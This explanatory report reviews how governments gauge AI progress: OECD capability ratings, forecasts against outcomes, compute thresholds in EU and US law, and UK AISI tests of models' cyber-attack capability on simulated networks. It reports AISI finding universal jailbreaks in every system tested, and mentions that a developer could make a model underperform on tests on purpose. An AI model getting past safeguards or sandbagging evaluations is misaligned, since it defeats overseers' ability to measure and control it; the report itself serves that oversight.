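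Being right about 2026 was also easier than it sounds. Once AI can answer every question on a test, a forecast of 100% is correct whether AI reached that level a month earlier or three years earlier. The OECD's *From PISA to AI*, a 2025 article by the team behind these studies, already treated it as known that ChatGPT could beat most students on tests like PISA, the OECD's exam for 15-year-olds. An official planning school reform would have found the date AI passed the test more useful than confirmation that it had.

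The OECD drew large conclusions from these ratings. Elliott's *Computers and the Future of Skill Demand* (2017), the report on the first round, found that only 13% of workers used literacy, numeracy and computer problem-solving daily at a level clearly above that of computers. The 2023 report estimated that AI could affect the literacy-related tasks of 59% of the workforce. Both figures depend on the panel's ratings being correct. If a few experts had pictured a different system, the estimates would have changed by millions of workers without any change in what AI could do.

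### Nine abilities and five levels

In June 2025 the OECD published a beta version of a broader set of ratings, the AI Capability Indicators, and asked for comments. The indicators rate AI on nine human abilities, each on a five-level scale. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 means that AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability.

A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists helped build the scales over five years, and another 25 researchers reviewed them. The group used test results where good tests existed, as for language and vision. OECD staff relied on the experts' judgement for abilities that lack formal assessments, such as creativity and social interaction. The ratings describe the best AI of any type in November 2024, so a rating may be based on a chess program or a robot rather than a chatbot.

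| Ability | Level | Main reasons for the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Wide knowledge and many languages, but invented facts and weak reasoning |
| Social interaction | 2 | Good memory of past exchanges, limited social perception |
| Problem solving | 2 | Superhuman planning in narrow fields; language models too unreliable |
| Creativity | 3 | Surprising strategies from the game-playing system AlphaZero |
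| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Some monitoring of its own understanding, trouble with unfamiliar information |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Generalises from stored knowledge, but does not learn as it goes |
| Vision | 3 | Copes with modest changes in lighting and shape |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robotic arms in tightly controlled settings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Set tasks in structured surroundings |

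The OECD explains that the clustering at levels 2 and 3 is an indirect result of how it built the scales. It put what AI had already achieved at the bottom and what remained difficult at the top, so AI was bound to land somewhere in the middle. The table therefore does not show that AI was halfway to human ability. The distance between levels is also not fixed, so a system could improve a great deal without reaching the next level, and a step up in vision need not represent as much progress as a step up in language.

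The standard for awarding a level isn't entirely clear. In one chapter the OECD requires AI to have "most aspects" of the capability described, and in another it says that AI at a given level can simulate all of them. The difference mattered for language, where the experts placed language models on the threshold between levels 2 and 3 and the OECD gave them a 3. The OECD also acknowledges that its scales are inconsistent about when AI will stop inventing facts. On one scale this happens at level 5, while on another AI can critically evaluate its own knowledge at level 3. Unlike the PIAAC study, the summary table doesn't show how much the experts disagreed.

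Parts of the table soon went out of date. The experts thought that language models were too brittle for level 2 in problem solving, including the preview of o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, trained to work through a problem before answering. Stronger reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek's R1, were out by the time the OECD published the indicators, but it left them for the next edition. On creativity, it described language models as unable to produce anything substantially different from existing human knowledge. That judgement held for less than two years. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by AI agents, that solves one of the Millennium Prize problems, a list of famous open questions in mathematics. Todd reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. These results have no bearing on the ratings for manipulation and robots,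 which could still be accurate.

The OECD planned its first regular update for the beginning of 2026. Any delay in revising the levels also affects *The OECD AI exposure measure*, which uses the same nine ratings and is meant to inform policy for the next five to ten years. An occupation can look safe either because it needs an ability that AI lacks or because the rating is two years old.

The OECD said it would recruit a permanent panel of experts during 2025 and survey it every month from 2026, on the model of a University of Chicago panel that regularly polls economists. Members would respond to statements about AI's capabilities, especially those that public benchmarks don't test. Monthly answers from a stable panel would avoid two of the PIAAC study's problems, the five-year gap and the change of members. The statements would still need careful wording, because experts can interpret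 them differently. If the statement is "AI can read a chart", one expert may think of a program trained on charts and another of a chatbot that has to cope with any image. The PIAAC study's numeracy ratings diverged in this way.

### Forecasts by researchers, superforecasters and the public

In a forecasting survey, experts estimate a future score or date, or give the probability of an event. The organisers usually report the median answer, so a few extreme views have little influence. But if the experts misread the question in the same way, or extrapolate from the same period of slow progress, the median will be wrong.

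Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with events and found that almost everybody had expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace. Many of the forecasts come from LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which puts the same questions to all three groups. Todd is on the panel, and two of the forecasts below are Todd's own, both higher than most of the panel's.

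| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
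| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open mathematics problem such as a Millennium problem | About 2054 (AI researchers) | September 2026 |

The last forecast, the median answer from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, is the most embarrassing. They knew the technology as well as anyone, and the event came 28 years earlier than they predicted. The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few to predict it, in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit, but among enough forecasters someone will nearly always be right, and an official in 2025 had no reliable way to tell that it would be Schmidt.

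AI beat all six forecasts in the table, but these misses are better read as one large error about the pace of progress, made by many people at once, than as six separate failures. If the forecasts had been well-calibrated medians and the questions unrelated, the chance of AI beating all six would have been one in 64. But the questions are closely related, because the same advances in reasoning models raised scores in both mathematics and programming. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss. Officials can't remove an error that forecasters share by averaging more of their forecasts.

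Todd gives two reasons for forecasting too little progress. The first is that progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so many of Todd's forecasts landed halfway between the old trend and the new one. The second is that straight-line forecasts can be badly wrong on tests where models still score in single figures. Suppose a model's score on a hard test rises from 2% to 4% in six months. A forecaster who expects two more points every six months will predict 10% after another year and a half. One who expects the score to keep doubling will predict 32%, though the doubling has to stop before 100%.

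Forecasters did better on the economy. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Todd's forecast of AI revenue, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may even turn out too high. In these data, experts underestimated what models could do but were about right on how slowly the wider economy would respond, so officials shouldn't assume that everything will happen sooner than experts forecast.

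A different selection of forecasts gives a different result. The anonymous website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) had settled five predictions by August 2026 and marked four as missed, all for being too optimistic about AI. Geoffrey Hinton had predicted that radiologists would become obsolete, Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, the head of Anthropic that AI would write 90% of code, and the head of OpenAI that agents would join the workforce. The one correct prediction was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

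Five cases are too few to settle much, and the site deliberately collects the loudest predictions. The two records are also more compatible than they look. Todd agrees that company leaders were too optimistic, but only slightly, and suggests that readers should have expected anything the leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months. The website gives the same mark to a prediction that comes true nine months late and one that never comes true, although the difference matters a great deal to an official planning a budget.

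Most of this evidence comes from outside government. The OECD's monthly survey would give officials their own source, but as planned it would mainly cover what AI can already do. To find out whether its experts can also forecast progress, the OECD would have to ask them how likely specific advances are by specific dates, then publish scores for their forecasts.

### The International AI Safety Report

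Governments have done more to commission reviews. The countries at the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England mandated a regular scientific report on general-purpose AI, and its first full edition appeared in January 2025. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one member of an advisory panel. More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, contributed to the report and had full discretion over its content. Scientists on the UN's climate panel have less freedom, because governments must approve their summaries for policymakers line by line.

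The British government commissioned the report, and the report's secretariat is based in AISI, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report. The secretariat provides operational support, but AISI's own tests are an obvious part of the evidence on frontier models, so the report is not a fully independent audit of AISI. Because of its remit, the report concentrates on risks and ways to reduce them, so the amount of space it gives to harms does not show how they compare with AI's benefits.

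The International AI Safety Report also has interim updates. One on capabilities came out in October 2025, and the *Second key update* (2025), on technical safeguards and risk management, followed in November. It makes no specific policy recommendations, a restriction that probably makes agreement easier among countries with very different AI laws.

Consensus writing loses information when experts disagree about the future. Suppose half of a panel expects AI to do most scientific research by 2029, and the other half doesn't expect it before 2045. Both halves can agree to say that the pace of progress is uncertain. That statement will be true whatever happens, so nobody can score it as a forecast. It also leaves out the fact that hardly anyone on the panel expects the change in 2037, the midpoint between the two camps. Despite their faults, the PIAAC ratings at least showed that five experts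 were near one end of the scale and four near the other.

Agreement is more valuable on questions of evidence. If a hundred specialists with different views accept that an experiment was sound, a minister can rely on it without choosing between rival experts. A single forecaster like Todd can't offer that agreement, however good the forecasts. A panel could provide both agreement and forecasts by printing its members' individual probabilities beside the agreed text.

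The International AI Safety Report could not avoid lagging behind the models it described. The first edition was finished in early December 2024, and before it came out OpenAI announced o3, which did much better than earlier models in programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio had to add a note saying so, because part of the report's account of the state of the art was already out of date when it was published. The 2026 edition appeared in February, seven months before OpenAI published its solution to a Millennium problem.

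The interim updates shorten the delay, but an official who reads the latest full edition may be reading about year-old models. At the pace AISI estimated for cyber tasks in early 2026, a year-old time horizon would be too low by a factor of about six.

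## Training compute as a stand-in for capability

Expert reviews can only describe models that already exist. Legislators wanted a measure that a law could apply earlier, and most of them chose training compute. A developer can estimate it while planning a model, without running a test. But it measures how much computation goes into training a model, and the capability that a given amount produces changes from year to year.

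### Why laws count operations

The case for compute rests on scaling laws, the finding that language models get steadily better at predicting text as developers train them with more computation. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, show the pattern across 231 models. Compute is a weaker guide to the specific abilities officials want to know about, such as turning a software flaw into a working attack. It gives some indication of a model's average score over many tasks, but Erben and colleagues don't consider it a reliable predictor of performance on any single one.

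The great advantage of training compute is that it can be estimated before a model is trained. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer knows one to three weeks before the main training run whether a model will cross a given compute threshold, and such runs typically take two to six months. An agency notified at that point has at least two months to prepare before the model is ready to test.

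The estimate itself is simple. A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and a token is a word or part of a word. For each token in the training data, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The total is therefore roughly

C = 6ND

where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

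6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

The shortcut's estimate is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but well below the 10²⁶ threshold in American laws. A more detailed calculation that allows for long training texts gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, so the shortcut is only about 6% too low.

Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for these N is the number of active parameters. Suppose a developer trains a model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active for each token, on 20 trillion tokens. The training compute is 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below every threshold, although the model has more than twice as many parameters as Llama.

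A regulator can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice and the length of the run. If 16,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, run at 40% of that speed for 70 days, they perform about 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations. The two methods usually agree to within a factor of two. A difference of that size wouldn't change which side of the threshold Llama falls on, but it could for a model near the threshold.

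Erben and colleagues would require developers to report both estimates, though they acknowledge that comparing two figures from the same company won't expose fraud. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that every regime it examines relies on developers' own figures and has no independent technical way to check them.

### What happens when a model crosses the line

| Law | Line | What crossing it triggers | Other criteria |
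|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notice to the Commission, model evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | The Commission can designate smaller models, and developers can contest the presumption of risk |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked in January 2025) | 10²⁶ | Reports to the federal government | A separate reporting duty for very large computing clusters |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Incident reports, whistleblower protection | Most duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
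| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10²⁶ | A transparency report | Published safety protocols only for developers with revenue above $500 million |

Under the EU Act, a model above the compute threshold is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model has crossed the threshold or will cross it. These duties have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

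President Biden's executive order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order, but California and New York kept the threshold. Both states count the compute used for later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) and Davis Polk. Any developer above California's threshold must report safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if a threat is imminent, according to a California Assembly analysis.

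Most of SB 53's other duties depend on revenue as well (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*). New York first counted a developer as large if it had spent more than $100 million on computing, but has since adopted California's revenue figure (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). All developers above the threshold still have to publish a transparency report when they release a model (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

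Revenue is a reasonable guide to which companies can afford the paperwork, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous their models are. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million, which would put 10²⁶ at roughly $70 million. A start-up with no sales could raise that from investors and train a frontier model, yet escape the heavier duties in both states.

### Capable models below the line

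Compute thresholds miss capable models mainly because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less training compute. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of two to six each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models by combining their scores on many tests, and its estimates vary much more. Within three families of models, the yearly reduction ranged from none to a factor of 50. Among the most efficient models of their time, the central estimate was a factor of nine, with a range of three to 40.

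These differences matter to regulators. The table shows how soon a developer could use 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold, to reach a hypothetical dangerous capability that would need 10²⁶ today.

| Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | Time until 10²⁵ operations are enough |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 years 4 months |
| 3 | 2 years 1 month |
| 6 | 1 year 3 months |
| 9 | 1 year 1 month |
| 40 | 7 months |

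Algorithmic progress may also not follow a single yearly rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested individual innovations and found that their combined value depends on the size of the model. In small experiments, the innovations together cut the compute needed by a factor of about eight. Switching from an older type of network to the transformer design behind today's language models cut it by a factor of 352 when the results were extrapolated to the larger training runs of 2023. That change made up 72% of the measured gains on a logarithmic scale, and most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training data. If progress comes in jumps like these, a regulator who lowered the compute threshold by a fixed fraction every year would be too strict in most years and much too late in a few.

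Compute thresholds probably already miss many capable models. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best freely downloadable models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier. Training such a model might take 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, assuming 30 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens. The comparison uses general tests, so a small model might be much further behind in specific skills such as cyber attacks.

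Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's outputs, which is called distillation. If the large model took 10²⁶ operations and the small one 10²⁴, the small one falls below every compute threshold even if it has much of the large one's ability. As first signed, New York's law covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The law's final definition of a frontier model, as quoted in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, doesn't mention distillation.

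Adding the large model's compute to the small one's total would be hard. A developer might generate 100 answers for every one it keeps, and might use the same answers to train several models. One public dataset contains output from 17 models, many of which have undisclosed training compute. Erben and colleagues would treat generating training data as a separate process from training. That makes the total easier to calculate, but it still omits the large model's compute.

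Thresholds also leave out the computing that people do after training. Suppose a model produces a working attack in 5% of attempts, and the user can easily check whether an attack works. With 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, but the model's training compute is unchanged. Running a model is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the price of a given level of performance may be falling by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year.

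*Beyond Training* (2026) reviews existing threshold regimes and finds none that imposes a duty based on the compute used to run a model. Erben and colleagues defend leaving this compute out of rules for developers because customers decide how much to use. That argument is only partly convincing, since developers train models to reason at length before they answer and can run their own models at any scale they can afford.

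### Harmless models above the line

The same threshold also produces false alarms. Llama 3.1 405B exceeds it, although the model is now more than two years old and far behind the frontier. The largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ operations by early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, and compute for the biggest models has been growing about fivefold a year. Erben and colleagues projected how many models would exceed 10²⁵ at three dates up to August 2026. Their estimates ranged from 25 to 2,007, and the AI Office could hardly have planned its staffing around so wide a range.

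Whether Llama counts as a false alarm depends on what officials are trying to find. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. That standard rises as the best models improve, but the compute threshold stays fixed, so an old model can become a false alarm without changing. By this definition, the Commission should raise the threshold. But if officials are worried about a particular capability, such as helping a novice break into a hospital's network, a model that has it keeps it when a better model comes out. If training a model with that capability came to need less compute, that would be a reason to lower the threshold. Erben and colleagues add that better defences could make an old capability less dangerous, which would be a reason to raise the threshold.

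One proposal is to look for new dangers by using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and to use other legal tools for capabilities that spread to smaller ones. This is a sensible use of a small staff, but the threshold would no longer warn officials when smaller, cheaper models gain a known dangerous capability.

### A first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these faults. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that compute is the best available "initial filter" for deciding which models deserve closer scrutiny, but that regulators shouldn't use it alone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that the burden on industry is light, since only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year.

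Alternatives to compute thresholds also have problems. A threshold based on training cost would correspond to a different amount of compute whenever chip prices changed, and companies could argue over whether to include salaries and failed experiments. Test scores would measure capability more directly, but they would be available only after training, and a developer could make its model underperform on purpose.

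The filter argument is persuasive, but misses are more serious than false alarms when compute is used this way. Suppose developers release 100 models in a year, five of which can find serious software flaws, and 20 models exceed the compute threshold, including four of the five. The agency then runs 16 unnecessary tests and never tests the fifth dangerous model. A first filter should therefore be fairly loose, as long as the agency has enough staff to run the tests. The argument is weaker for the EU Act than for a law that only requires a test, because a false alarm under the Act brings the full set of duties unless the developer can rebut the presumption.

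The Act lets the Commission designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. Erben and colleagues cite this power in answer to critics who point to capable small models. But the Commission first has to find out that such a model is capable, and the compute threshold is meant to help it decide which models to examine.

### The Commission's unfinished revision

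Article 51 of the Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary, which the Commission can do without a new law. France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that the Commission was preparing in July 2025 to brief member states on its plans.

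That October, the European Commission (2025) announced six outside studies on how to classify models, including the one by Erben and colleagues. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it twice a year. They also discuss tying it to the frontier, for instance by setting it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. If that run took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵, and Llama would fall below it. A moving threshold would make planning harder for developers and give leading companies a reason to be selective about what they disclose. Other studies look at measuring capability directly and at a model's reach. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* covers harms that grow with the number of users, such as bias, which compute doesn't measure.

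In February 2026 the Commission made a review of the compute threshold one of its priorities for the year but lowered the priority of work on the other criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April it still hadn't committed to a change, although tens of models were expected to cross the threshold within months. *Beyond Training* still gave the threshold as 10²⁵ in September, after enforcement had begun. Even the tenfold increase that Erben and colleagues recommend would offset only about 17 months of growth in the compute used for the largest training runs, if it keeps growing fivefold a year.

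## How state institutes test models, and the UK record on cyber capability

Regulators can use a compute threshold to choose which models to examine, but measuring what those models can do requires running them on tasks and counting the successes. British officials had tested more than 30 frontier systems this way by the end of 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Cyber capability is a good part of that record to check because AISI has kept publishing results on similar tasks. AISI has usually been careful in testing what the newest model could do, but it has underestimated how fast models were improving.

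### From access to a published score

AISI needs the developer's agreement to test an unreleased model. Some of these relationships are broad, such as its research agreement with Google DeepMind. The developer usually keeps the model on its own computers and gives AISI an API, a connection for sending prompts and receiving answers. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says in its appendix that the institute sometimes gets this access before release, or with different safeguards from those the public will face. AISI often can't train the model further, which is one reason it thinks it may underestimate what models can do.

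The version AISI tests, called a checkpoint, may not be the final one. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of the OpenAI model from 10 to 13 November 2026. OpenAI launched the model within about a week, and AISI published its results on 1 December. Officials could therefore have known the results before the launch, but the public learned them roughly two weeks after it.

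AISI ran that test with the model's cyber safeguards off, because otherwise a refusal would look the same as a failure. If a model can solve 60 of 100 tasks but its safeguards block 50 of those, a tester who leaves the safeguards on will record a score of 10%, which could rise to 60% as soon as somebody finds a way around the safeguards.

AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it has tested. This is a technique that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. The effort required varies widely. For requests about biological misuse, getting past the safeguards took an expert 10 minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. Scores with the safeguards off are therefore a reasonable guide to what a skilled and patient attacker could get from a model, but not to what an ordinary user will get.

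The simplest tests are sets of questions, which AISI uses heavily in biology and chemistry. Most of its cyber tests are short agent tasks, in which the model can run commands and use tools as well as write answers. In a typical task, called capture the flag, the model has to break into a small, self-contained system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A program can grade the result by checking whether the model found the text. AISI has to use other language models to grade some biology tests, in which the answer is a long set of laboratory instructions.

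AISI sorts the cyber tasks into four levels by the experience a person would need. The lowest level requires technical skills but little knowledge of security. The apprentice level requires one to three years of professional experience, the practitioner level three to ten, and the expert level at least ten. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice tasks. Two years later the best models completed half, and AISI had seen a model complete an expert task for the first time.

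No model had completed an expert task before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, completed them 73% of the time. An official's conclusion in early 2025 that models could not complete expert tasks would have held for a few weeks or months, and been badly wrong a year later.

Language models don't give the same answer every time, so testers repeat each task. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* usually uses ten runs per task, though AISI gave Mythos Preview five on the short tasks. Repeating runs removes only some of the uncertainty. Suppose a model attempts four tasks ten times each and succeeds 10, 8, 3 and 1 times. Its average is 55%, with a standard error of about 21 percentage points under AISI's formula, which treats each task as one observation. Running each task a hundred times would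 hardly change that error, because nearly all of it comes from differences between tasks. Testing 100 tasks with a similar spread would cut it to about four points.

The score also depends on the scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools and organises its work. AISI once spent two weeks improving a leading model's scaffold without changing the model, and the success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points.

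Outsiders can check only part of AISI's testing. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* doesn't name the models in its charts, and AISI withholds the details of its most sensitive tasks to prevent misuse. AISI's separate articles on Mythos Preview and the OpenAI models are more useful to critics because they name the model and usually give the number of attempts.

### What a time horizon measures

A success rate stops being informative as it approaches 100%, and a score on one set of tasks can't be compared directly with a score on a harder set. AISI therefore also estimates time horizons, using a method developed by METR that looks at how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. A simple curve of this kind is

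p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The curve gives these values for an invented model with h = 64 minutes and k = 1.

| Time an expert needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 94% |
| 16 minutes | 80% |
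| 64 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours 16 minutes | 20% |

This model's time horizon is 64 minutes at 50% success and 16 minutes at 80%. If its success fell more steeply, with k = 2, the 80% horizon would be 32 minutes and the 50% horizon would still be 64. A time horizon is therefore close to meaningless without a success rate. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses 50% and finds that models had passed one hour by mid-2025, while AISI's later work uses 80% and gives much shorter times.

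The later figures come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026. It gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has a time horizon of 16 minutes. AISI uses this to mean that the model would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, if it could use 2.5 million tokens per task and the tasks resembled those in AISI's test. The model itself might take two minutes or two hours. The figure does not apply to everything a security expert can do in 16 minutes, because the test covers only certain skills, such as working out how a program functions without seeing its source code.

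The token limit is deliberately low to keep results comparable over time, but this understates what the models can do. AISI found that without the limit, recent models succeed so often that it can't calculate a time horizon.

AISI discloses that it has timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the lengths of the rest. If every estimate were twice as long as it should be, all the time horizons would be too long, but their growth rate would be correct. The measured growth rate would be too high if experts overestimated only the long tasks, because the newest models are the ones that complete them.

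Only six tasks in the suite take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with the token limit. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt with the limit, and the sixth on every attempt after AISI removed it. Testers need some tasks that a model often fails to estimate its time horizon properly, and AISI had almost none for these models. It could show that they were good at the day-long tasks in the suite, but not whether they could also complete tasks that take an expert three days or three weeks.

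The fit uses few models, so one unusual model could distort it. AISI checked this by leaving out each model in turn, and the doubling time it had estimated before Mythos Preview stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This suggests that no single model distorts the estimate much, but the check can't detect a fault in the tasks, which all the models share. METR's results are better evidence on that because METR uses different tasks, mostly in software engineering. AISI used those results to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024.

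### A growth rate revised twice

AISI estimated in November 2025 that the cyber capability of frontier models was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded both trends. AISI said it was unclear whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

The table shows what each rate implies, starting from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes.

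| | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon after one year | 45 minutes | 94 minutes |
| Time until it reaches 8 hours | 3 years 3 months | 1 year 11 months |

Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025. With that model as the starting point, the November estimate implies an eight-hour time horizon around the beginning of 2029, and the February estimate implies one in the late summer of 2027. By May 2026 AISI had tested a model that completed all six tasks of eight hours or more in its suite. Six tasks are too few to prove an eight-hour time horizon, and Sonnet 4.5 may already have been a little below the trend. Neither point comes close to explaining an error of more than a year on the faster estimate and more than two and a half years on the slower one.

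AISI did warn that the *Frontier AI Trends Report* "should not be read as a forecast", and the May article says the same of the fitted curve. This makes the growth rate less useful for planning. The body of the report also gives eight months as an estimated upper bound, so a shorter doubling time doesn't contradict it. But the executive summary says only that task length is doubling "roughly every eight months", so anybody who read only the summary, as busy officials tend to, would have missed the qualification.

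The two estimates also cover different periods, so both could be correct. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers growth from early 2023 to mid-2025, whereas the 4.7-month estimate starts in late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Doubling every eight months would produce 3.75 doublings in the 30 months from early 2023. If the last eight of those months ran at the faster rate, they would account for 1.7 doublings, leaving about two for the previous 22 months, or one every 11 months. On those assumptions, eight months was an accurate average for the whole period but a poor guide to 2026, because growth had sped up. Todd's forecasts went wrong in a similar way, by falling between an old trend and a new one.

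Part of the speed-up may come from a change in how AISI measured task lengths. Experts estimated all the task lengths behind the published eight-month chart, whereas the later work uses experts' actual completion times for over a third of the tasks. AISI hasn't separated the effect of better timings from that of better models. METR's similar growth rate suggests that most of the speed-up was real.

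AISI made the February estimate internally and first described it publicly in the May article, when two models had already done better than it predicted. Publishing it then was much better than leaving the old figure in place, but until May an official outside AISI who relied on its published doubling time would have been using eight months.

### Practice networks

Short tasks test skills separately, but a real attack on a company can require dozens of steps across many computers, and an early mistake can make later steps impossible. AISI uses cyber ranges to test whether models can carry out such attacks. In the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it published results for the first three of nine stages in an early range. Models were getting better at the easiest stage but rarely completed the other two. AISI concluded in December 2025 that frontier models "still struggle" with realistic multi-step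 attacks.

Four months later, Mythos Preview completed one, "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. AISI reported in April 2026 that the model had completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Success on a long chain of steps can appear suddenly. If a model has one try at each of 32 independent steps and a 90% chance of succeeding at each, it will complete the whole attack in about 3% of attempts. At 96% per step, it will do so in about 27% of attempts, and at 98%, in about 52%. Real models can go back and try again, so these figures don't describe Mythos Preview, but they show how a small gain in reliability can turn near-constant failure into frequent success. An agency that reports only completed attacks will see little progress before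 that jump. The average number of steps completed shows progress earlier, and AISI was right to publish it.

AISI then received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 completed it in three. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be luck, since a model with a true success rate of 45% would get either result fairly often.

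More convincingly, the newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", succeeding in three of ten attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes this range as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The earlier checkpoint had failed, but AISI warned in April that this did not necessarily show weakness against industrial equipment, because the model got stuck in the ordinary computer systems that came first. If AISI had written that Mythos Preview couldn't attack industrial systems, the newer checkpoint's result would have contradicted it within weeks.

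| Range | What it simulates | Defences | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small company network, 32 steps | None active | Mythos Preview 3 of 10, newer checkpoint 6 of 10, GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system, 7 steps | None active | Newer Mythos Preview checkpoint 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Hardened network of a research company | Automated protection, nobody responding | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12, GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11, GPT-5.6 Sol none |

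In The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, the model starts with access to the network, no one tries to stop it, and it isn't penalised for setting off alarms. A model that succeeds under these conditions might still fail against a defended network, so AISI set out to build harder ranges.

### Zero Energy

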